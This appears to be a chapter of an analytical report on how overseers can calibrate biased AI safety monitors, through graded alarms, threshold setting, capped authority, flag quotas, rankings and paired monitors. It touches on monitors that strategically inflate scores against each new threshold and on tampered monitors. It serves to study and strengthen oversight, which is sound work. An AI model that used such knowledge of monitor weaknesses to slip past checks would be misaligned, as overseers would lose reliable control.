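A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, indicates a level of confidence, such as "warning" for a doubtful case and "danger" for a clear one. Ideally, people act at once on the clear alarms and spend their checking time on the doubtful ones. Grading is valuable when a monitor is biased toward raising alarms, because its flags range from almost certainly harmless actions to blatant violations.

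People often get less from the extra information than they could. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". Participants who saw the number did no better than those who saw only the colour. The instructions said that higher numbers meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely. Even perfect use of the number would have raised accuracy only from about 95% to 96%, by the standard formula.

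Bartlett and McCarley list six earlier studies in which graded alarms improved performance and two in which they didn't. The benefit may depend on how busy people are, but not consistently. According to Schuler, graded alarms helped in a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues only when people's other task was hard. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, graded alarms sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when it was hard.

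Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) report that three-level alarms have outperformed yes-or-no alarms with low thresholds, because people respond differently to each level and so better distinguish true alarms from false ones. They also suspected that a fourth level might backfire if people simplify the task by treating the two lowest levels alike. The four-level alarm would then work like a three-level one.

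A small recent study suggests that people may do better with plain alarms than with graded ones when the aid is accurate. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search baggage X-rays for forbidden items. With an aid that was right 70% of the time, half of the plain "danger" alarms were correct. The graded version split these alarms into "danger", which was right 69% of the time, and "warning", which was right 41% of the time, but people did not do significantly better with it than with the plain version. When the aid was right 90% of the time, people did worse with graded alarms than with plain ones, and worse than the aid alone (d′ of 1.9 against 2.6). Only six people used each aid, so the result needs replication.

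These difficulties with graded reports arise when a person has to turn an unfamiliar number into a decision hundreds of times a day. An overseer that processes the reports by machine avoids them, because a program can apply a threshold to every score exactly as instructed.

### Telling people about the bias

If people discount alarms badly because they don't know how a monitor is biased, telling them should help, but the format of that information makes a large difference. Schuler describes a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 doctors estimated how likely a disease was after a positive test. They were right in 10% of cases when given the test's properties as probabilities, and in 46% when given them as counts of patients.

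An overseer can describe the eager monitor in either way. "It flags 98% of harmful actions and 50% of harmless ones" is accurate, but readers have to combine it with the base rate to work out how likely a flag is to be right. "Of every 5,048 flags, 98 are right" states this directly. Schuler cites other experiments that support the same conclusion. For example, people used a targeting aid for soldiers more appropriately when they knew how often its verdicts were right. In a flight simulation, telling people the aid's detection rate brought no improvement.

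Experience can also teach people how far to trust an alarm. In Schuler's own experiments, participants learned after each trial whether the alarm had been right, and their behaviour moved toward the best strategy over time. Those who knew the alarm's reliability from the start adjusted only slightly faster. Overseers of AI agents rarely get this feedback, because they seldom find out when a monitor misses something.

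Bias is harder to correct for when it comes from human advisers with a stake in the decision. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when the adviser discloses the conflict of interest. Disclosure also made some of the advice worse. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers feel morally entitled to exaggerate once they have disclosed the conflict, and that they exaggerate further because they expect the listener to discount their advice.

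Sah (2019) repeated a later experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict of interest, but the people they advised showed little or no sign of discounting it more. Disclosure could therefore leave people relying just as much on worse advice.

In the experiments on advisers, disclosure usually means a general warning that the adviser gains from a high estimate. An overseer who has measured a monitor can be much more specific and say how many flags in a hundred are right. The experiments show that a general warning is a poor substitute for a measured correction, particularly if the adviser can react to the warning, but they don't show that a measured correction would fail.

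### Good judgement or fatigue?

People who ignore alarms may be judging them correctly. If few alarms are right and each takes an hour to check, an overseer may have better uses for the time, just as the rational overseer in the earlier model ignored a monitor that raised alarms too readily. But people may also ignore alarms because they have stopped paying attention, which is usually called alert fatigue. They will then overlook even an alarm that would obviously deserve action if they read it.

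The share of alarms that people override doesn't show whether they are dismissing the right ones or dismissing them indiscriminately. Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 drug warnings, of which 50 matter, and doctors override 950. If they act on the 50 that matter, they have made no mistakes. If they act on 50 at random, they will miss 47 or 48 of the important ones on average. The override rate is 95% in both cases. Similarly, an overseer who dismisses 95% of an AI monitor's flags could be discounting them correctly or missing most of the real problems.

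Overseers may pay attention to an alarm even if they don't respond immediately. In *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008) found that air traffic controllers sometimes acted independently of a safety alert and sometimes waited for more information before acting on one. Researchers who counted only prompt responses would mistake some of this behavior for neglect.

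To separate judgement from fatigue, a study has to establish how often the alarms were right. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues that come close to doing this. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant where between 10% and 90% of alarms were right, depending on the group. When they couldn't check alarms, most settled on responding to nearly all or nearly none, and they ignored nearly all only in groups where at most half were right. When they could check whether an alarm was true, far fewer ignored it. This looks more like judgement than fatigue, because people who had become numb to the alarms would have had little use for a way to check them.

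In the last of those experiments, a heavier workload made people ignore more alarms. An ideal overseer would do the same, because checking alarms takes time away from other work, so the result isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. We can't tell whether the participants ignored too many alarms without knowing how much each task was worth to them.

The results of Wiczorek and colleagues are harder to explain as good judgement, because their green cue was equally informative in both groups, yet people in one group ignored it. The sensitivity (d′) of people using Dixon and colleagues' alarm, which went off too readily, is also hard to explain this way. Even if the alarm was useless, they could have done as well as unaided people by ignoring it, provided that it didn't distract them. Bartlett and McCarley's participants underused an aid that was right 93% of the time, so not all neglect is a reaction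 to poor alarms.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of alarms. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the alarm biased toward sounding went off 72 times and the one biased against it went off eight times, but 32 of the 72 alarms were false and none of the eight were. They point out that the interruptions may have done some of the harm, and suggest equalising their number. An experiment on AI monitors could do the reverse, keeping the share of correct flags fixed while giving some people ten flags a day and others a hundred. If the people with a hundred flags recognised a smaller share of the real problems, the difference would be due to the number of flags.

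### What a false alarm really costs

If people examine each flag less carefully as the number of flags grows, a monitor biased toward raising alarms can let more harm go unnoticed. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and staff have no evidence besides the flags. The chance that they properly examine a flag falls by one percentage point for every 100 flags, a rate invented for illustration.

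| Monitor | Flags | Share examined properly | Harmful actions flagged | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 5,048 | 50% | 98 | 48 |
| Overseer's threshold | 1,655 | 83% | 84 | 70 |
| Reluctant | 275 | 97% | 50 | 49 |

The eager monitor flags almost twice as many harmful actions as the reluctant one, but the staff find no more of them. An overseer who looked only at the monitor's detection rate would think that 98% of the harm had been found.

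The calculation also changes the estimated loss from a false alarm. Let the loss from properly investigating a harmless action be 1, and the loss from a miss be 99. At the overseer's own threshold, staff have an 83% chance of properly investigating one more false alarm, which adds 0.83 to the expected loss. The extra alarm also makes staff less likely to examine each of the 84 flagged harmful actions, and the resulting misses add another 0.83. Staff waste slightly less time on the other false alarms, which saves 0.16. The total is about 1.5, so an overseer who counts only the time for an investigation underestimates the loss by a third.

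A false alarm does more harm when the overseer's attention is limited, so the monitor should require more evidence before raising an alarm. On the evidence scale from the earlier example, the best threshold rises from 1 to about 1.3. A monitor set at 1 would be unbiased for an overseer with unlimited attention, but for this overseer it is slightly biased toward raising alarms.

Attention will decline more steeply in some workplaces than in others. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots did better with the alert that went off more readily, so for them the fall in compliance was worth accepting. An overseer can measure the decline among its own staff by slipping known violations into the flagged cases and comparing how many they recognise on quiet and busy days.

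## Can the monitor be made to use the overseer's threshold?

An overseer that knows which threshold it wants, after accounting for the burden of extra alarms on its staff, can try to get the monitor to use it. This can achieve more than any reinterpretation of flags. In the example with d′ = 2, moving the eager monitor's threshold from 0 to 1 would cut the overseer's weighted errors from 1.6 to 1, whereas dropping flags at random raised them to 2.7. The overseer can put its error weights in the monitor's instructions, train the monitor to apply them, or ask the monitor for a score and set the threshold itself.

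### Telling the monitor

Models have their own thresholds for escalating a case to a human. *Act or Escalate?* measured these thresholds in eight models, using records of human decisions such as whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, and which of two films a viewer preferred. For each case, the model made a prediction and then either acted on it or escalated the case. The prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. A model's threshold was the estimated accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases.

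That accuracy is the model's implicit threshold. A model with a higher threshold escalates more readily, even when it is probably right. The last column shows how many times worse a mistake would have to be than an escalation to justify the threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
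| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model raises alarms more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini raises them less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The researchers then told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. Given that ratio, a model should escalate whenever the stated accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

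| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the costs alone, perhaps because it always reasons a little. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini was wrong in 13% of cases, although the prompt contained both numbers it had to compare. The prompting tests used only this one cost ratio, so they don't show whether a monitor told that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm would start flagging at a 1% chance of harm.

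A model that weighs the costs correctly can still misjudge its own accuracy, and an instruction about costs doesn't correct that error. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were right 80% of the time on average, close to the true 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low for some groups of loan applications and 27 points too high for some groups of online comments.

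Overseers may find it easier to describe the strictness they want in words. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had five models judge whether AI agents had behaved safely, under a strict policy and a lenient one that covered the same six kinds of misconduct. The strict policy allowed no exceptions and told the judge to call doubtful cases unsafe, while the lenient one counted only clear and significant violations. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of a judge's 200 verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so the wording moved the threshold in the intended direction.

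Controlling how far the threshold moves is harder. Human annotators had already labelled every case by both a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the two labels agree. For the four cheaper judges, the switch changed 30% to 68% of verdicts on clear cases, not much less than the 34% to 78% on ambiguous ones. The two human standards disagree on only about 10% of cases in the full benchmark. The judges' policies didn't match the annotators' standards exactly, but a gap this large suggests that changing the wording can move a judge's threshold much further than a person would expect.

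Rewording a policy also changed some verdicts, even though three annotators confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. The cheaper judges changed between 1% and 8% more verdicts than they did when the researchers reran the same prompt. Weng and colleagues' figures show a far larger response to a real change in strictness, although they conclude that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. For the strongest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, rewording had no more effect than a rerun, while the lenient policy changed 59% of its verdicts.

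Instructions about strictness may matter less when the evidence leaves little room for judgement. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well small models marked answers to test questions when they were given the correct answer. Telling one of the best, Qwen3-14B, to be strict or lenient changed its accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether its threshold moved. Weaker judges lost more accuracy. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient cut its accuracy from 87% to 77%, and telling Phi-4-mini to be strict cut its accuracy from 88% to 76% when it reasoned at length.

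### Training the monitor

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) gives more exact control, at least when the monitor already has a probability to work with. *Act or Escalate?* trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers. Each answer takes the accuracy from the prompt, converts it into an error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result is above 1. The training covered six cost ratios from 2 to 50 and left out the film task. Afterwards, the model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every task, including the film task.

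When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, performance fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50, the made-up figure rarely matters, because the model should escalate at any accuracy below 98%. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the right choice depends heavily on the true accuracy. The model was right only 48% to 68% of the time at that ratio.

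The training taught the model to apply costs to a probability it was given. A monitor watching an AI agent usually has to estimate the probability of harm itself. If its estimates are reliable, the overseer has little need to teach it the arithmetic, because a line of code can compare an estimate with a threshold.

Developers can instead train a monitor on labelled examples of misconduct, but this can shift its threshold on other material, as it did when Yang and colleagues trained one on insecure code.

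### Taking the threshold away from the monitor

The overseer can avoid relying on the monitor's threshold by asking for a score and deciding for itself where alarms begin. Schirmer and colleagues show how to do this with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the overseer has n labelled harmless cases and will accept a false alarm rate of at most ε. For each possible threshold, it counts the number k of harmless cases that would set off an alarm. It then picks the threshold that raises the most alarms while still satisfying

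(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

Adding one to both the number of false alarms and the number of harmless cases allows for the limited sample, as if the next harmless case were certain to cause a false alarm. With 1,000 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, the overseer can accept a threshold that causes up to nine false alarms. With fewer than 99 cases and the same limit, even a threshold that causes no false alarms fails the test.

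The guarantee limits the false alarm rate on new cases to ε on average over all the labelled samples the overseer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold with a higher rate. A stricter version lets the overseer also limit the chance of this happening. If the overseer accepts a 5% risk of exceeding a 1% false alarm rate, it needs at least 299 harmless cases, and the resulting threshold usually catches less harm.

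The overseer can use the same method to limit misses instead, by taking labelled harmful cases and picking the threshold that raises the fewest alarms while keeping misses within the limit. Harmful cases are harder to collect. If 1% of actions are harmful, the overseer would have to label about 9,900 random actions to find the 99 it needs for a 1% limit on misses.

A limit on false alarms holds even when the scores are poor, but the monitor then catches less harm. Schirmer and colleagues used the method to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With false alarms limited to about 30%, they caught over 90% of the wrong solutions using scores from a purpose-built model, but only about half using scores based on the probability the solving model had assigned to its own words.

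The limit still has to reflect how the overseer weighs false alarms against missed harmful actions. In the example with d′ = 2, the overseer's best threshold has a false alarm rate of 16%. If the overseer chose a limit of 1% to be cautious, the monitor would catch only 37% of harmful actions, and the weighted errors would double.

The labelled cases also have to resemble the ones the monitor will score in use. A change in the base rate doesn't affect the false alarm limit, but longer tasks or a new kind of harmless work might. This monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold, so every extra step is another chance for a false alarm. A threshold set on short conversations could therefore exceed the false alarm limit on long ones.

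### Choosing the threshold by cost

An overseer can also skip the limit and pick the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled cases. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, do this for content moderation. A language model labels posts and videos, and a small second model estimates the chance that each label is correct. Its inputs include the probabilities behind the label, the language model's stated confidence, and whether that model reports that the evidence or the policy is unclear. If the estimated chance is below a threshold, the label goes to a human reviewer. The researchers try a range of thresholds on held-out cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

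The paper puts the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an uncaught error, based on reviewers' pay and the customers that errors would drive away. A review is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 64%. But the paper's cost formula credits each caught error twice, because it leaves out the cost of the error and then also subtracts it. The formula makes a review seem worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 32%, so it favours sending too many labels to review.

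The mistake also inflates the savings. For GPT-4o-mini on text posts, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38, compared with $127 for accepting every label. Their figures imply that the rule sent 148 labels to review and caught about 100 of the 150 errors. Correcting the mistake raises the cost to about $123, only about $4 less than accepting every label.

The second model is still good at finding errors. With 148 reviews, it caught about as many as the best of the simpler confidence measures caught with 331. The reviews barely reduce the total cost here because they cost almost as much as the errors they prevent. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the same 148 reviews would cut the total cost by more than half.

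### Twenty-one evaluators in a school product

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make monitors in daily use less prone to raising alarms. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, has 21 evaluators that each check its products' output for one fault, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Analysts were wasting time on false alarms. Once, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy evaluator, and the share of responses that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses had not become worse.

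The team rewrote many of the evaluators' instructions so that they would fail a case only for unambiguous or pervasive faults, and chose a model for each evaluator separately. It also ran most evaluators several times on each case, up to five, and raised an alarm only if every run found a fault. Repetition gives the overseer a crude score, the share of runs that flag the case, even if the monitor only answers yes or no. Requiring every run to agree sets the threshold at the top of that scale. With five runs, a harmless case that each run flags half the time sets off an alarm only 3% of the time. A blatant fault that each run flags 99% of the time sets off an alarm 95% of the time, but a milder fault that each run flags 80% of the time is missed two times out of three.

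On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the median evaluator now flags 0.04% of cases. That figure counts all flags, right or wrong, and nobody had sorted the cases into faulty and sound beforehand, so it isn't a false alarm rate. The team chose its settings partly because they produced fewer flags on these same cases, so the rate on new cases could be higher.

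Rohlfs and colleagues judged 24 of the original 4,002 flags to be correct, and 43 of the final 88. The improvement is large, but they relied partly on fixed rules to check the first set and reviewed every flag in the second by hand. The rise from 24 to 43 is odd, because a higher threshold can only remove flags. The new models and instructions may have found faults that the old ones missed, or the fixed rules may have dismissed some real faults. The paper also describes the 20 remaining flags from one evaluator as false alarms in one place and as confirmed faults in another. Only the first description fits the total of 43.

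To check for misses, the team wrote 570 blatant faults. The final evaluators caught all of them, while one of the original evaluators had caught only 73% of its set. This is reassuring about severe failures, but the test doesn't measure how many moderate faults the evaluators now miss.

### When the monitor adapts to the threshold

An overseer with no labelled cases can tell the monitor how serious each kind of error is, but it can't check what threshold the monitor then uses. If the overseer has a few hundred labelled cases, it is safer to set its own threshold on the monitor's scores, provided they are fine-grained enough. Either way, it has to repeat the measurements when the underlying model changes.

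A strategic monitor is harder to correct. In the cheap-talk model, telling the monitor the overseer's costs doesn't help, because it already has this information and still slants its reports. Setting a threshold on its scores also fails if developers keep retraining the monitor to get more of its reports investigated, because its scores will rise to clear each new threshold. After each round of retraining, the guarantee doesn't hold until the overseer labels new cases, because the labelled scores came from the old version of the monitor.

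Eventually the monitor gives the same top score to every case above its own threshold, so the overseer can only flag all of those cases or none. For the eager monitor in the example, those cases include half of all harmless actions. If the overseer's limit on false alarms is 16%, it has to set a threshold that flags nothing, which keeps the guarantee but catches no harmful actions.

Training can remove the cause of the bias if it rewards the monitor for scores that match the true labels, regardless of what the overseer did with each report. The overseer then needs separate sets of labelled cases for training and for setting the threshold. If it used the same cases for both, the scores would probably separate harmful from harmless conduct better on those cases than on new ones, so a threshold that met its limit on those cases could break it in use.

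## Which rules get more out of a monitor that keeps its bias?

Many overseers can't retrain their monitor, because a vendor supplies it or they have too few labelled cases. They can still change the rules for acting on its reports. An overseer can let the monitor decide within limits, cap the number of flags it can raise, consult another monitor with the opposite bias, or penalize exaggeration. All four can help even against a strategic bias.

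### Letting the monitor decide, up to a limit

In the earlier example with graded responses, every severity from 0 to 1 is equally common, and the monitor's preferred response is always 0.1 stronger than the overseer's. As long as the overseer stays free to respond as it likes, no conversation can bring its average loss below 0.03. Goltsman and colleagues also worked out the best rule for an overseer that gives up this freedom. The rule lets the monitor choose any response up to a cap of 1 − b, which is 0.9 here.

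The monitor then picks its own ideal response for every case up to a severity of 0.8, and 0.9 for anything worse. For cases below 0.8 the response is always 0.1 too strong, a squared error of 0.01. For the rest it is at most 0.1 too strong or too weak. The overseer's average loss is

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

which comes to 0.0087, less than a third of the loss with the best possible talk. With a bias of 0.01, the loss would be about 0.0001 instead of 0.0033.

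The overseer does better if it binds itself to accept the monitor's choice, because it would otherwise correct for the bias. If the monitor chooses a response of 0.5, the overseer can work out that the severity is 0.4, and would rather respond with 0.4. But if it made that correction, the monitor would start exaggerating again, which it has no reason to do when the overseer accepts its slightly excessive responses.

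The overseer sets the cap at the average severity of the cases that reach it. Those cases range from 0.8 to 1, so the overseer would choose 0.9 for them anyway. For a reluctant monitor, the rule is reversed, and the overseer sets a minimum response of 0.1.

Goltsman and colleagues also prove that adding randomness can't improve on the cap. If the overseer responded more weakly to mild cases, the monitor would exaggerate those cases unless the overseer made the stronger responses unpredictable enough to deter it. With a bias of 0.1, that unpredictability would hurt the overseer at least six times as much as the weaker responses helped.

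All this assumes that every severity is equally common. Suppose instead that 98% of actions are completely harmless and the severities of the other 2% are spread evenly. A monitor with authority would respond to every harmless action with 0.1, and the overseer would lose about 0.01 per case. Without a monitor, the overseer could respond to every action with 0.01 and lose only 0.0066 per case.

The overseer can fix this by also banning weak responses, from just above 0 to just over 0.2. For a harmless action, the monitor must then choose between no response and one of just over 0.2. It would ideally choose 0.1, so no response is slightly closer, and the overseer's loss drops to about 0.0002. But a slightly harmful action now gets a response about 0.2 too strong, so the overseer should be confident that such actions are rare before adding this ban.

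An overseer may know the monitor's bias but not how common each level of severity is. For that situation, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, look for the rule with the best guarantee across all possible distributions of severity. Their rule gives the monitor its ideal response in mild cases if the disagreement there is small enough, uses a different lottery over responses for each report in the middle, and applies a single lottery to all severe cases. With a constant bias of 0.1, the simple cap already keeps the average loss at or below 0.01 under any distribution, and by their equations the lotteries improve that guarantee by only about a millionth.

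Giving the monitor authority to decide doesn't help the overseer when the only choice is whether to investigate, because a monitor whose flags the overseer follows already applies its own threshold.

### The risks of a monitor that acts

Some monitors already have authority of this kind, such as the classifier that blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. A monitor that acts can do damage before anyone has read its report. The calculation above also depends on the overseer knowing the size of the bias. If the overseer sets the cap at 0.9 but the monitor's true bias is 0.5, the overseer loses 0.142 per case, compared with 0.083 with no monitor. If the monitor only gave advice, the overseer could ignore it once the bias became obvious.

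A cap also limits how strong each response is, but not how many there are. A monitor that may pause agents but not shut them down could still pause a thousand of them in an afternoon if someone tampered with it. So it seems sensible to limit the number of actions too, and to give the monitor only powers whose effects staff can reverse. That would rule out deleting an agent's work but usually allow pausing the agent, except when it is halfway through moving a database.

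### Rationing flags

Overseers that can only choose whether to investigate need a different approach, and they can look at many cases together. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) give the example of officials asking a voter how strongly she feels about an issue. If strong feelings count for more, she will always claim to have them. But if officials ask which of two issues she cares about more, she has no reason to lie.

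A monitor and its overseer can likewise agree about which of two cases looks worse but disagree about how much evidence justifies an investigation. Suppose ten cases have probabilities of harm of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, and so on up to 0.95. The overseer, with a threshold of 0.6, wants to investigate the top four. An eager monitor with a threshold of 0.4 would flag the top six. The overseer then tells the monitor to flag exactly four.

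By the cost formula from the cheap-talk model, flagging a case with probability p changes the monitor's expected cost by (aF + aM) × (t − p), where t is its threshold. With four flags, the total change is

(aF + aM) × (4t − the sum of the four probabilities).

The threshold now appears only in 4t, which is the same whichever cases the monitor picks. The monitor therefore does best by flagging the four worst cases, which make the sum as large as possible. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1, which would otherwise flag nine cases out of ten, picks the same four.

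Probabilities in real batches won't be so evenly spaced. The table shows the overseer's average loss per case when cases are drawn at random and every probability is equally likely. A false alarm still counts as a loss of 3 and a miss as a loss of 2.

| What the overseer follows | Cost per case |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 1.00 |
| Ordinary flags from the monitor with a threshold of 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Quota of 2 flags in 5 cases | 0.70 |
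| Quota of 4 in 10 | 0.65 |
| Quota of 40 in 100 | 0.61 |
| Flags from a monitor that shares its threshold | 0.60 |

The extra loss from using a quota depends on batch size, not on the monitor's bias, so quotas help most with badly biased monitors. If a monitor's threshold is 0.5, the overseer loses only 0.625 per case with ordinary flags, and a quota would need batches of about 25 to do better.

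With an eager monitor, setting a maximum number of flags works slightly better than requiring an exact number. In about one batch in eighteen, fewer than four cases are above 0.4, and a maximum lets the monitor use fewer flags. A reluctant monitor needs a minimum instead. A limit on flags also protects staff from fatigue. Having people review a fixed number of an AI agent's actions, chosen by a monitor, is a limit of this kind.

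### Rankings

The overseer can also ask the monitor to rank the whole batch and then decide for itself how far down the list to investigate. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, prove that such rankings are credible however strong the bias on each case, provided that both sides want a stronger response to a worse case and the cases are otherwise alike. Moving one case up the list moves another down, so the monitor can't exaggerate every case at once. Unlike capped authority, this doesn't require the overseer to commit in advance. In a ranked batch of ten, the fourth case from the top has an average probability of 7/11 (0.64) and the fifth only 0.55, so an overseer with a threshold of 0.6 chooses to investigate exactly the top four.

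Rankings work for graded responses too. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011) studies a principal (here, the overseer) who assumes nothing about the agent's bias except that the agent (the monitor) wants stronger responses to worse cases. Having the agent rank the cases then gives the principal the best guaranteed result under the worst possible bias. If severity runs from 0 to 1 and all severities are equally common, the overseer responds to the mildest of ten cases with 1/11, the next with 2/11, and so on up to 10/11. This gives the overseer 9/11 of the benefit of full information.

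Frankel shows that a fixed total is better if the overseer knows that the bias is the same in every case but not how large it is. The monitor chooses all ten responses, but they have to add up to 5. Its bias would lead it to raise every response by the same amount, but the fixed total prevents that, so it makes the differences between responses match the differences in severity.

| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 | Overseer's average loss | Does the overseer need to know the size of the bias? |
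|---|---|---|
| Best possible talk about single cases | 0.0300 | Yes |
| Ranking of 10 cases | 0.0152 | No |
| Capped authority | 0.0087 | Yes |
| Fixed total for 10 cases | 0.0083 | No |
| Ranking of 100 cases | 0.0017 | No |

The figure for the fixed total allows a few responses to fall slightly outside the scale. A ranking does better than talk about single cases once there are five cases, and better than capped authority once there are nineteen. The fixed total is more fragile than the ranking, because a monitor that preferred middling responses for every case could satisfy it by giving each one 0.5.

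*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) finds that quotas are also the best rule when the decision maker is unsure both what the sender wants and what information it can provide.

### When quotas fail

A quota assumes that the overseer knows roughly how many cases deserve a flag. Only a quarter of random batches of ten contain exactly four cases above 0.6. In the others, the monitor has to leave out cases the overseer would investigate or flag some the overseer wouldn't. This causes an average of 1.2 wrong decisions in a batch of ten, but only 3.9 in a batch of a hundred. The wrong decisions involve the cases closest to 0.6, so they do the overseer little harm.

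Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, put general limits on this kind of error. In one example, a doctor must prescribe three drugs in fixed proportions. With 200 patients, on average at most 10% get the wrong drug. With very many patients and a quota that understates the need for one drug by a percentage point, fewer than 2% do. One mismatch can cause others, because a doctor who has run out of one drug may give a patient another, which then runs short for someone else. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that no other rule without payments can guarantee fewer errors.

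These limits are reassuring if cases vary independently, but an AI agent's actions may all get worse together after a model update. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of an analyst who ranks stocks. With enough stocks, the ranking shows almost exactly how each one compares with the market, but not where the market is going. Similarly, a ranking of an agent's actions looks the same if they have all become more dangerous.

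In the example with d′ = 2 and 1% of actions harmful, a quota of 1,655 flags in 10,000 actions would make the eager monitor use the overseer's threshold. Suppose an update then doubles the share of harmful actions to 2%. The overseer would now want about 2,700 investigations. Under the old quota, the monitor misses 33 of the 200 harmful actions, instead of the 18 it would miss with about 2,700 flags. The number of flags stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the change, but random review of unflagged actions could.

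McGovern and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the overseer knows nothing about how severities are distributed or correlated. Under fairly general conditions, this overseer gains nothing by linking cases and should apply the best single-case rule to each. So an overseer has reason to prefer capped authority if it knows the bias but not the base rate, and a quota if it knows the base rate but not the bias.

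A quota also fails if the monitor and the overseer disagree about how bad different harms are. Suppose the monitor treats a missed privacy violation as twice as bad as a missed coding fault, while the overseer considers them equally bad. If the monitor's threshold for coding faults is 0.4, it places more value on flagging a privacy case at 0.5 than a coding fault at 0.7. It will therefore flag the privacy case first, although the overseer wants only the coding fault investigated.

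Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that rankings stay credible when differences of this kind are small, but often not when they are large. A professor who favours students from her own field can still credibly rank the students within each field. The overseer could therefore set separate quotas for privacy and coding, though each quota would cover a smaller batch. No quota helps if the monitor prefers that harm go unnoticed, because it would use all its flags on the safest cases.

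Cases that arrive one at a time cause a subtler problem. In an example adapted from Frankel, a monitor can flag only one of two cases, each equally likely to be harmless, middling or severe. The monitor considers a middling case almost as serious as a severe one, while the overseer considers it almost harmless. If both cases arrived together, the monitor and overseer would agree on which to flag. But if the first case is middling and the second hasn't arrived yet, the monitor will flag the first, while the overseer would rather save the flag. Waiting for a full batch avoids this disagreement but delays the response to earlier cases.

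### Two monitors that lean in opposite directions

A biased monitor is most believable when its report goes against its bias, so two monitors with opposite biases can each give credible reports that the other can't. Suppose one monitor is biased toward responses 0.1 stronger than the overseer's ideal, and a second toward responses 0.1 weaker. The overseer asks the first only whether a case is mild and the second only whether it is severe. In one stable outcome of the model, the first monitor calls a case mild when its severity is below 0.2, and the second calls it severe when its severity is above 0.8. The overseer responds with 0.1 to mild cases, 0.9 to severe ones and 0.5 to the rest.

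At a severity of 0.2, the eager monitor's ideal response is 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, so it has no reason to move the boundary. It would sometimes prefer a response of 0.9 to a case at 0.7, but it can't get one because only the reluctant monitor can call a case severe. The overseer's average loss is 0.019, compared with at least 0.03 for any conversation with either monitor alone. *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu, 2018) finds this pattern more generally: the advisers most biased toward strong responses are informative when the right response is weak, and vice versa.

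In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan study a decision maker who consults two experts one after the other. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If the experts can also rebut each other, the decision maker may learn everything they know. By this result, an overseer whose monitor is biased toward raising alarms should not expect a second monitor with the same bias to help.

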